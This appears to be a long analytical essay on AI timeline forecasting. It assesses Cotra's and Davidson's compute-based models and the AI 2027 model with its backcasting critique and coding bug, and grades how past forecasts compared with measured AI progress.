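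A more accurate estimate of that input wasn't enough to produce a better forecast, however. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. About 30 of them answered questions that correspond to Cotra's inputs. They expected the computation needed for a fixed result to halve every 1.6 years, equivalent to 1.5x a year, which is closer to 3x than her estimate was. But they also expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost only $35 million, which developers had exceeded by 2023, and spending to double only every 8.4 years after that.

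With the superforecasters' median answers as inputs, Cotra's model gives a date of about 2090 for transformative AI. Hadshar warns that the superforecasters probably didn't accept the model, and that the question on algorithms covered only image classification. Their answers still show why an analyst should check every input.

### Estimating algorithmic progress

Cotra wrote that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained leading image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and recorded how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a landmark model of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement halved every 16 months on average, an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year.

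She then lengthened the 16 months to between two and three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow test but not on a transformative system that nobody has built. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about 30% of the gap between 1.3x and 3x, and the paper's 16-month figure accounts for the rest.

Alexander attributes this to the choice of task. Later research found that the apparent rate of algorithmic progress differs by an order of magnitude between easy tasks and hard ones. By 2019, researchers had found most of the easy ways to match AlexNet with less compute, but there was still much to find at the leading edge. If so, Cotra had good data about the wrong task, and even careful statistical analysis of those six classifiers wouldn't have revealed the problem.

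The 3x figure is uncertain too. Crox notes that Epoch AI had few data points, combined different evaluations and couldn't separate better algorithms from better training data. Some critics also think the method doesn't distinguish ways of matching existing models with less compute from improvements in new, larger models. To allow for this, Crox used 1.5x a year in his most conservative scenario.

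Another way to check the estimate is to add up the known improvements. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* does this, drawing on work by Gundlach and colleagues (2025). Using a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each piece of text, made training perhaps two to three times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues found that five other changes, including a better tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces), together gave less than a 1.5x gain. The post allows another factor of two for techniques their study left out.

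Together these come to about 9x at most, which is only two years of progress at 3x a year. The 9x excludes other kinds of algorithmic improvement that the post treats separately, such as techniques that let models handle longer texts. But the comparison suggests that famous changes to network design can't account for 3x a year by themselves.

Part of the difficulty is that the efficiency gained from a change may depend on the size and type of model. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, outperforms older designs at current scale but does worse at small scale, so an experiment on small models would understate its value. Other changes help one family of models but not the next, which would make progress look faster than it is.

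Epoch AI notes in its newsletter that disputes over when human-level AI will arrive depend enormously on how fast software improves. If physical computation grows 3.6x a year, the division above gives about 16 years for twelve orders of magnitude when algorithms improve 1.5x a year, and about 12 years when they improve 3x. Crox also considers 10x, in case reinforcement learning has sped up the search for better methods, which would shorten the time to about 8 years.

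### Fixed values made the forecast look too certain

Marius Hobbhahn identified algorithmic progress as the weak input early, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). He argued that Cotra's estimate of it was too low and that progress seemed faster on language models than on image classifiers. He also argued that the model was overconfident because it used fixed rates for the fall in prices and the improvement in algorithms. He wanted a range for each rate that could change over time.

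When a model fixes an input at one value, its forecast leaves out the uncertainty in that input. Suppose physical computation grows 1.9x a year, roughly as Cotra expected after 2025. Gaining twelve orders of magnitude then takes 30 years if algorithms improve 1.3x a year, and 16 if they improve 3x. A model that considers only 1.3x leaves out those 14 years of uncertainty. Cotra used a wide distribution for the computation required, but not wide enough to make up for this. Her model gave less than a 10% chance of a date as early as the one many forecasters now consider most likely.

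Alexander thinks that if these inputs had been given ranges, a formal sensitivity analysis, which varies each input to see how much the result changes, would have shown that algorithmic progress was crucial. That is probably true, but the range would have had to be wide enough. Cotra's range, a doubling every two to three and a half years, covers only 1.2x to 1.4x a year. Even Hobbhahn's most aggressive version, a doubling every 1 to 1.3 years, reaches at most 2x a year.

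Hobbhahn's main version gave a median of 2036, 16 years earlier than Cotra's. He assumed that algorithms improve 1.5x to 1.7x a year and that a transformative system needs about 30 times less computing power, relative to the brain, than Cotra had assumed. He also assumed that hardware prices would fall more slowly, but later said this was probably a mistake because he had measured chips at a higher numerical precision than AI developers normally use.

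If measured growth continues and transformative AI becomes affordable in 2036, his forecast will have been right because his errors offset each other. Algorithms and hardware would both have improved faster than he assumed, so transformative AI must also have required more computation than he assumed.

### Davidson's model with new inputs

Crox changed more than the growth rates in his update. He ran the interactive version of Davidson's model with each of his two changes separately, then with both.

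| Settings | AI can automate the whole economy |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original inputs | around 2040 |
| Measured growth in computation and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower computation requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

Crox then worked out three scenarios: the fastest, in which computation and algorithms keep improving at their current rates, and two in which their growth slows. The dates ranged from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030. Alexander reports 2030 as the result of putting Epoch AI's numbers into the model, but those numbers alone gave late 2034. The rest of the change came from lowering the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

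The two writers also differ on Davidson's original date. Crox gives about 2040, and Alexander gives a median of 2043. These are probably two outputs of the same model. Crox's figure comes from a single run with one central value for each input, whereas a median summarises many runs with different values, so they can differ. The three-year figure that sometimes appears beside them is Davidson's median for how long the move from 20% to 100% automation would take.

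Crox derived his lower requirement by assuming that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development, and that they represented about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. He then applied Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude. He had some evidence for the 2.5%, including tests of AI agents on research engineering, but he called the figure hard to ground empirically and also considered 1% and 10%. The 2030 date is therefore a new forecast that depends on this guess, and its agreement with other recent forecasts doesn't show that the corrected model works.

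The feedback loop that Davidson added is also largely untested. In Crox's version, AI contributes little to research until about a year before full automation, and Alexander wrote in February 2026 that self-improvement had barely begun to have an effect.

The two models' shared structure has held up better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, had argued that some new approach would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. Alexander sees no such approach up to 2026 and finds that progress has come mostly from more computation and more efficient use of it. Epoch AI kept the structure in a later model but derived the required computation from scaling laws rather than from the brain. These laws relate a model's performance to its size and training data.

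That is some evidence for the structure, but the test was easy to pass. Analysts can count almost any new technique as a gain in algorithmic efficiency, including one that Yudkowsky might have called a new approach. The structure would have failed only if more computation and better efficiency couldn't describe the progress at all.

Training runs have reached only the lowest of Cotra's anchors for the computation required, the lifetime anchor. Crox's figure of 10²⁷ FLOP for the systems of late 2024 assumes 2022 algorithms. Cotra used 2020 algorithms, and adjusting for two more years of progress at 3x a year raises the figure to about 10²⁸, her central estimate for the lifetime anchor. Those systems had nothing like the effect of the Industrial Revolution. This is some evidence against the lifetime anchor, to which she gave only 5% of the weight, and almost none against the others. At 10.7x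 a year, the largest training runs would reach the next anchor, at 10³² FLOP, around the end of 2028.

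## Running a model backwards: the dispute over the AI 2027 timelines model

Cotra's and Davidson's models went unchecked for years, but a critic tested the AI Futures Project's first timelines model within three months by running its equations backwards in time. The model accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The test exposed a coding error that had moved the forecast by about nine months. It also started an argument about how well a forecasting model has to match history before anyone should use it.

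### The April 2025 model

Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, tried to date the arrival of a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The simpler of their two models, which drew most of the criticism, has five steps:

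1. Start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon, which was 15 minutes.
2. Choose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland's central value was 10 years of working time (20,000 hours), and Nikola Jurkovic's was 1.5 months (about 250 hours).
3. Choose how the doubling time changes. The first doubling takes 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, 45% that the doubling time stays the same, and 10% that it lengthens.
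4. Add four months for the coder to become cheap and fast enough, and subtract about one month because companies have better systems than they have released.
5. Shorten the total to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

If each doubling takes a fraction α less time than the last, and the first takes T₀, then n doublings take:

t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) ÷ α

titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, rearranged this to give the horizon H at time t:

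H = H₀ × (1 − αt ÷ T₀)^(ln 2 ÷ ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative, so H goes to infinity when the bracket reaches zero, at t = T₀ ÷ α. With the model's values, that is 45 months after the start, around the beginning of 2029. The table shows how long H takes to reach each required horizon with the central values, before steps 4 and 5.

| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
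|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The two forecasters' requirements differ by a factor of 80. That difference adds 28 months if every doubling takes the same time, but only eight months on the superexponential curve. The superexponential result is much more sensitive to α. Lowering α from 10% to 8% moves the point of infinity from 45 months to 56, yet the April version fixed α at 10% in every superexponential run.

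Step 5 treats half of AI progress as growth in computing power, which AI assistance doesn't affect, and half as better algorithms, which it does. As the code implemented it, the rate of progress was:

rate = ½ × (1 + m), where m = m₀ × (m₁ ÷ m₀)^(p ÷ P)

Here m is the research multiplier, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up algorithmic progress. It starts at m₀, about 1.1, and ends at m₁ when the superhuman coder arrives. Jurkovic's central value for m₁ was 5.5 and Lifland's was 8.5. P is the total progress needed, in months at the 2024 rate, and p is the progress made so far.

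With Lifland's central values, the superexponential curve needs 41 months of progress (37 plus four for cost and speed), which the multiplier shortens to about 21 months. As titotal pointed out, the multiplier also makes the "exponential" version of the model superexponential in calendar time.

### What the equations implied about the past

titotal, a computational physicist, noticed that nothing in the formula for m ties it to 2025. If p is negative, the formula gives a multiplier for earlier years, and someone who had started the simulation in 2022 should have obtained the same history.

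When run backwards, the model gave a rate of progress of about 0.6 in 2022, so by titotal's calculation AI progress had since become 66% faster. The formula holds computing power fixed, so all of that speedup had to come from algorithms. A rate of 0.6 requires an m of about 0.2, which means AI assistance would have sped up algorithmic progress by a factor of four or more in three years. Jurkovic's estimate, published with the model, was that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

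A multiplier below 1 also makes no sense if 1 means no help from AI. By titotal's calculation, the multiplier for a superhuman coder would have to be only 1.17 for the same equation to give 1.0 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025.

titotal then compared the model's time horizons with METR's data. The superexponential curve fitted poorly. Its doublings already took longer in the past, and the multiplier slowed past progress further, so the curve fell too slowly as it ran back and left the early systems with horizons that were too long. The "exponential" version came closer, though titotal didn't consider it a strong fit.

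Another objection was that the starting horizon had little effect on the forecast. When one Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model still put its most likely date for a superhuman coder in 2026, because the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on T₀ and α. titotal also found that a widely shared graph, which Scott Alexander had called AI 2027's prediction, did not come from the model. The graph left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, not 10%.

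The code for the forecasters' preferred model differed from its published explanation. The model began by estimating when AI systems would match the best human on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research engineering. The explanation said this date came from an S-curve fitted to past scores. In the code, each forecaster had instead entered a range of dates by hand, and Jurkovic's central date was outside the curve's 80% range.

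### Six curves through the same points

titotal also fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's data. One was the model's own superexponential formula, without the research multiplier, and its best fit had a first doubling of 0.3855 years and an α of 8.38%. The other, called "quadexp", also speeds up, but more gently, and never reaches infinity. They fitted the data almost equally well. By 2030 the horizon was infinite on one and a few months on the other.

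To show how much such choices can change a forecast, titotal drew six curves and calculated when each would reach the horizons the two forecasters required. Each curve had a plausible explanation for any data it didn't fit.

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The AI 2027 superexponential, with research multiplier | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
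| Steady doubling at the 2024–25 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve with a ceiling at 10 hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of them. The two fastest have since failed. In June 2026, METR's usual scoring gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, and 80% horizons are several times shorter. The other four can't yet be ruled out in this way, because none of them reaches either level before 2027.

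The forecasters agreed with this part of the critique and wrote that it would have been at home on their own blog.

### The errors the forecasters accepted

In their reply, published in late 2025, the forecasters traced the odd history of the research multiplier to a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the amount by which the multiplier exceeds 1:

m = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × ((m₁ − 1) ÷ (m₀ − 1))^(p ÷ P)

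As the model runs backwards in time, the multiplier for AI's help approaches 1 in this version, whereas it approached zero in the published one. This version also has a lower multiplier on the way to a superhuman coder. Lifland and colleagues had intended the multiplier to be 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code gave 3.06. Fixing this alone moved the model's median date by about nine months.

The bug had also affected the comparison with METR's data, as a single system shows. METR's figures put GPT-3's 80% horizon at about two seconds. Running Jurkovic's central values back from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-3's release in 2020 gives roughly these horizons:

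| Curve | Published code | Intended formula |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 13 seconds | 4 seconds |
| "Exponential" | 1 second | 0.1 seconds |

Fixing the code reversed which curve matched history better in the backcast. With the published code, the exponential version is one doubling from the measured value and the superexponential is nearly three away. With the intended formula, the superexponential is one doubling away and the exponential about four. The forecasters said they had got lucky, because they hadn't tested how the model backcast before publishing it, and that such a test would have revealed the bug.

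Their check on the multiplier itself is weaker evidence. Nobody had directly measured how much past AI systems had sped up research. They collected six people's estimates instead, and the corrected formula roughly matched the average. But the six were Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three scholars working with the group, so the formula matches the judgement of people close to the model.

The forecasters accepted several other criticisms. They removed an argument that the shrinking delay between finishing and releasing a system supports superexponential growth, after titotal showed that the shrinking delay is evidence against such growth. They apologised for the graph, which also had a bug, and agreed that the RE-Bench step had no real purpose. They paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, whose suggestions had led to an update in May 2025. The largest change in that update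 allowed for diminishing returns to research effort.

Together, the corrections moved the simpler model's median date for a superhuman coder, on Lifland's parameters, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters called this a normal amount of revision for a new field, though the 27-month shift nearly doubled the 28 months originally forecast.

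### Why they expect doublings to get easier

The forecasters kept the superexponential curve. They conceded that their original case for it was underdeveloped, but concluded that they should have given it more weight than 45%. They agreed that the recent speed-up in METR's data was weak evidence and relied instead on two theoretical arguments.

One of the forecasters' arguments, which Kwa and colleagues also made, is that growth in the time horizon must become faster than exponential at some stage if developers can build an AI with an infinite horizon. The forecasters expect this change to be gradual, so growth should start to exceed the exponential trend well before the horizon becomes infinite.

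A toy model discussed on the AI Futures Project's blog makes this easier to see. It represents what a person can achieve as a straight line, h₀ + h × t, where t is the time spent. Suppose an AI starts ahead but gains less from each extra hour, following a₀ + a × t. The person catches up at:

t = (a₀ − h₀) ÷ (h − a)

That time acts as the AI's horizon. If the AI starts 10 units ahead and the person gains one unit an hour, an AI that gains 0.5 units an hour has a horizon of 20 hours. At 0.75 units an hour the horizon is 40 hours, and at 0.875 it is 80. Each doubling of the horizon needs half as much improvement as the last. If the AI also gains one unit an hour, the person never catches up.

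Lifland and colleagues had themselves questioned infinite horizons in the original write-up. METR scores an AI by its absolute success rate and doesn't compare it with a person's. If even a very capable system fails more often as tasks get longer, its success rate will drop below 80% at some length, and its horizon will be finite. titotal objected instead that an infinite horizon, read literally, implies a task that a person could finish only with infinite time, and titotal thinks people could accomplish a lot if they had long enough.

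In their reply, the forecasters said that an infinite horizon requires only that an AI can do every task people can do. To address the doubt about success rates, they imagined human programmers working 100 times as fast as normal. If a programmer has at least a 2% chance of finishing a task in one attempt, and can tell when an attempt has worked, 100 attempts give a more than 86% chance of success. On that reasoning, a fast enough system could keep its success rate above 80% for tasks of any length. But the example assumes that the chance of success in a single attempt doesn't keep falling as tasks get longer, and nobody has data on tasks that take years.

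They also argue that progress should be faster on long tasks, because the skills those tasks require carry over from one to another. In their view, moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, whereas moving from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. titotal thinks slower progress on long tasks is at least as likely for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones.

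Even if both arguments are right, they don't show when the bend begins or how sharp it is. Lifland's intuition is that doublings become substantially easier somewhere between horizons of weeks and months. He also estimated the difficulty of each doubling without looking at what his answers implied for the formula, and they suggested that it was too aggressive at short horizons. He kept the formula because he found no better curve that was equally simple.

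The forecast depends heavily on this choice. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) examined the AI Futures Project's next model, which still uses the formula. Changing only the parameter for how much easier each doubling gets could move the date of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The note suggests that the time horizon is too loosely defined to determine this parameter, and recommends estimating how much AI speeds up research instead.

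### Facts, and what a model is for

Some of this dispute was about facts, and the two sides settled most of those questions, including whether the code interpolated the multiplier as intended and whether the graph came from the model. Whether long doublings are easier is also a factual question, but the evidence to answer it doesn't exist yet.

The remaining disagreement is about the purpose of a model. titotal holds that a model needs either strong theoretical support or a good match with existing data before people base decisions on it, and that this one had neither. With 11 data points and at least nine parameters, it could produce almost any forecast. titotal advised making plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

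The forecasters replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Law school costs a lot at the start and pays off over decades, so even someone who ignores AI when deciding whether to go is making an assumption about it. The forecasters argued that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone, and compared their work to war games about Taiwan, which help people prepare without predicting how a war would go.

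The forecasters also argued that a poor fit to the past shouldn't automatically override judgement. METR's series is short and noisy, and it combines three sets of tasks with different properties. The forecasters give much less weight to systems before GPT-3.5 because those systems' scores come from METR's very short tasks, and they doubt that GPT-3 could reliably do even two seconds of work. The exponential version of the model was bound to fit badly because they deliberately gave it a shorter doubling time than the historical average.

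These are fair reasons to tolerate some misfit, but they also weaken the reply. If the early points matter little, then it also matters little that the corrected superexponential curve passes near them. The war-game comparison is limited too, because a war game doesn't produce a probability that war will begin by a given year, while this model gave a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Readers can use the scenario to think through a fast transition whether or not the model fits, but the 55% depended on formulas that the forecasters later changed.

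### The model of December 2025

The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. On Lifland's central values, the old time-horizon model had dated the superhuman coder to January 2027 with superexponential growth and to September 2028 with steady doublings. The new model gave December 2031, three to five years later. The group broke down the five-year difference as follows:

| Change | Approximate delay |
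|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Computing power and research staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |
| Other revised parameters, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |

The group attributes only 0.6 years of this to new measurements, which showed 80% horizons growing more slowly than the old central values implied. Most of the rest came from changes in how the group modelled research. The old model assumed that if AI doubled research effort, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely, even though good ideas become harder to find. Lifland had corrected that in May, and the new model also treated AI assistance before full coding automation as less useful.

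A forecast can therefore move by years even when events go almost exactly as the forecaster expected. Backtesting the two models on 2024 and 2025 would hardly have helped to choose between them, because their forecasts differ mainly over assistance from AI systems that didn't exist yet. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again in its 2026 updates.

Both forecasters also used their judgement to adjust the new model's output. Lifland moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He had similarly moved the old model's date from December 2028 to 2030, and thought the later date now looked more accurate.

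### Estimating a transition that has never happened

After coding, the new model has to forecast how AI gets better at "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This skill determines how quickly progress continues once AI writes all the code:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Research effort improves software, better software produces more capable AI, and more capable AI has better taste. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on two numbers. One is m, redefined here as the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. The other, β, measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. If nothing else changes, each doubling of research speed takes this many times as long as the one before:

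2^(β ÷ m − 1)

With the group's central values, 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, the result is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. If m were 27% higher, the doublings would all take the same time, and with a still higher m, each would be faster than the one before. The doublings get faster in 38% of the group's simulations.

The model measures taste against the range among human researchers. It assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. Combined with the central value of m, this implies that AI gains about 1.35 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in effective compute, which is below the rate of about 1.7 at which the loop starts to accelerate.

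Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a similar figure of about 1.2 standard deviations, while also allowing for more and faster copies of the AI. But it calls this a rough guess "with huge error bars", so the agreement adds little support.

No AI system had yet moved from the level of a median researcher to that of the best, so the group estimated the rate from how quickly AI had passed through the human range in other skills. The group describes its evidence as historical data on a variety of metrics. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published such data in 2020, though it isn't clear whether the model uses it. Its pages include *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020). Summaries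 from AI Impacts (2020) also cover draughts and ImageNet, a test of image classification.

| Task | Part of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | about 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | more than 30 years |
| Draughts | Beginner to superhuman | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | about 21 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

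The longest time is 16 times the shortest, and a 27% change in m is enough to determine whether the research loop speeds up or slows down. The five histories therefore vary too much to show which it does.

The rows also cover different parts of the human range. According to Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Go programs took twenty years to go from losing to children, even with a heavy handicap, to beating a world champion, but only six months to go from never having beaten a professional to beating a world champion. For research taste, the relevant range is from a typical professional to the best, which is much narrower than from beginner to champion. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882 for the highest-rated player on record, so if programs improved steadily, the last 500 points took about 12 of the 49 years.

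The model also uses progress per unit of effective compute, but AI Impacts' figures are in calendar years. If the effective compute of chess programs doubled every 18 months, it would have grown by nearly ten orders of magnitude over 49 years. At 1.35 standard deviations per order of magnitude, the programs should have gained about 13 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the worst and the best of eight billion people on a normal distribution. Chess would then suggest slower progress than the model assumes, while three years for ImageNet could suggest faster progress.

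The choice of tasks also introduces a bias. Crossing times exist only for skills in which AI has already crossed the range, so the average leaves out skills in which it is still stuck and makes progress look too fast. Crossing times can also be hard to measure. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project inspired by AI Impacts, set out to collect them for several tasks but changed course, partly because researchers had tested some programs only against experts, which doesn't show when a program passed a beginner or an average player.

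Finally, games and image tests produce a clear score after every attempt, which helps developers train and measure systems, but a choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong. The histories justify expecting the crossing to take between a few years and several decades at past rates of growth in computing power, but they only weakly support any particular value of m. A more direct test would give AI systems and researchers the same set of proposed experiments, ask them to pick the most promising, and then run all the experiments.

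## Comparing retrodictions with forecasts made in advance

The AI Futures Project's model has since been tested on forecasts made in advance, which is a stricter test than a backcast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published new forecasts from the model on 16 August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In early November METR estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its systems, and the forecasters worked out that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the group's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

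They then filtered the model, keeping only the simulated histories in which the speed-up had reached 1.7 by November 2026. The filtered model matches the November figure because they selected runs that did, so the match doesn't support the model. The August forecast, however, is evidence against either the model or METR's estimate.

A forecast made in advance also tests choices that a backtest takes as given, such as which trend to extend, which starting figure to use and how far to adjust the result by judgement. If the forecaster gives ranges, readers can check those too, because about one outcome in ten should land above the 90th percentile if the ranges are well judged. But each event happens only once, and its measure can disappear before the due date. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025, so a forecasting question about it never got an answer.

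### The record

Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked AI researchers in 2016 and 2022 when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Alexander graded their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey from the website AI Digest about the year ahead, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results.

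*AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and the AI Futures Project checked its predictions for that year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, published forecasts for 2026 on Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about METR's time horizons for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In the table, annualized revenue is one month's revenue times twelve.

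| Forecaster | Made | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace's survey | 2016 | AI writes a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | None |
| Grace's survey | 2022 | The same | 2025 | 2023 | Too late |
| Grace's survey | 2022 | AI plays poker at World Series level | 2027 | 2019 | Too late |
| Steinhardt's contest | 2021 | Best MATH score | 52% in 2025 | 50.3% in mid-2022 | Too low |
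| Steinhardt's contest | 2021 | Best MMLU score, mid-2022 | 57% | 68% | Too low |
| AI 2025 survey | Early 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| AI 2025 survey | Early 2025 | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| AI 2025 survey | Early 2025 | OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| AI 2025 survey | Early 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
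| AI 2025 survey | Early 2025 | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none |
| AI 2025 survey | Early 2025 | Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| AI 2025 survey | Early 2025 | Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
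| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too low |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Too early |
| Cotra | January 2026 | Longest 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | At least 16 hours by May | Open; she soon called it too low |
| Cotra | January 2026 | Top ECI score, end of 2026 | 169 | 167 in September | Open; close |
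| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Longest 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May | Open; probably too low |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | AI speeds up progress at least 1.7 times by November | Under 4% | 1.7 times, from METR's estimate | Too low |

### The older surveys and the 2021 contest

The 2016 survey looks accurate by Alexander's count. Its 352 researchers put six milestones too early and six too late, and the only result outside their 90% ranges was that AI still hadn't beaten the best people at the video game Angry Birds. Grace repeated the questions in 2022 with the same wording and mostly new respondents. Nine milestones arrived earlier than that survey's median answer and none arrived later. Eight of the nine fell outside the 90% ranges.

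AI had already reached some of those milestones when the researchers answered. Grace had kept them so that the two surveys would match. The median answer for poker was 2027, although a program had beaten champions in 2019. The median answer was 2025 for both sorting unfamiliar objects into groups and writing simple sorting code, which AI had learned to do by 2021. A few respondents noticed and answered zero years.

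Confusion over a trick question can't be the whole explanation. Alexander's graders judged that ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, met five more milestones that the median researcher had expected to take between four and ten years. But the grading is rough. Alexander counts human-level speech transcription as achieved in 2022 in one table and doesn't count it in the other.

Alexander suspects that researchers choose a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of a task, whatever year it is. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the median milestone moved three years further into the future. If respondents tend to place moderately hard tasks five to ten years away, their forecasts will look accurate when progress takes that long and wrong soon afterwards. The wording of a question also greatly affected the answers. In 2016, the median answer was 2061 when Grace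 asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 when she asked about every occupation instead.

The 2016 forecasts would look worse today than when Alexander graded them, because he could grade only what had happened by then. The 2016 respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals in 2066, and the 2022 respondents expected this in 2037. By August 2026, according to Planned Obsolescence, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics with software-checked proofs.

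Steinhardt's forecasters made a similar mistake over a shorter period. The best MATH score was 6.9% when they started, and they expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt thought even this was surprisingly fast. Systems had nearly reached the 2025 forecast by the middle of 2022. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) called this progress "much faster than predicted".

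Part of the miss came from the contest website, which limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. A participant commenting on *AI forecasting one year in* gave a 40% chance that a wider range would have included the MMLU result. For MATH, the same participant was 90% sure the result would still have been above their 95th percentile. The forecasters did somewhat better on two tests of image and video recognition, where the results were unlikely but not extreme.

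After that miss, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022 for scores a year later. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU result at the 66th. Two results are too few to establish that his ranges were well judged, but they show that a forecaster could place both scores near the middle of a range a year ahead.

### How AI 2027 has fared

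The AI Futures Project grades its scenario by pace, where 1 means that a quantity moved as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. The group first estimated the overall pace at about 65% of what it had predicted, and later at nearer 75%. These estimates depend on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, so the group averaged over categories to keep those seven from dominating the result. Weighting each prediction equally in the first grading would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

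The largest error was on SWE-bench Verified. In the scenario, scores rose 13 points by mid-2025, from 72% to 85%, but actual scores rose only 2.5 points. In Kaliaperumal's list, the first score above 85% dates from April 2026, eight to ten months later than in the scenario.

Readers have disagreed about the time horizon because the group published two versions of its forecast. In August 2025, tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in *tdko's Shortform*. A commenter called it strong evidence against the superexponential model because the *AI 2027* graph showed four hours by the end of the year. But that graph contained an error. In the group's later grading, 80% horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace on the graph but 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the model itself.

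That central run also implies an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. To get there from the 3 hours 6 minutes reached in May, the horizon would have to double more than five times in under eight months, or once every 45 days. METR has not measured nearly such fast growth over a comparable period, so this forecast is probably too high.

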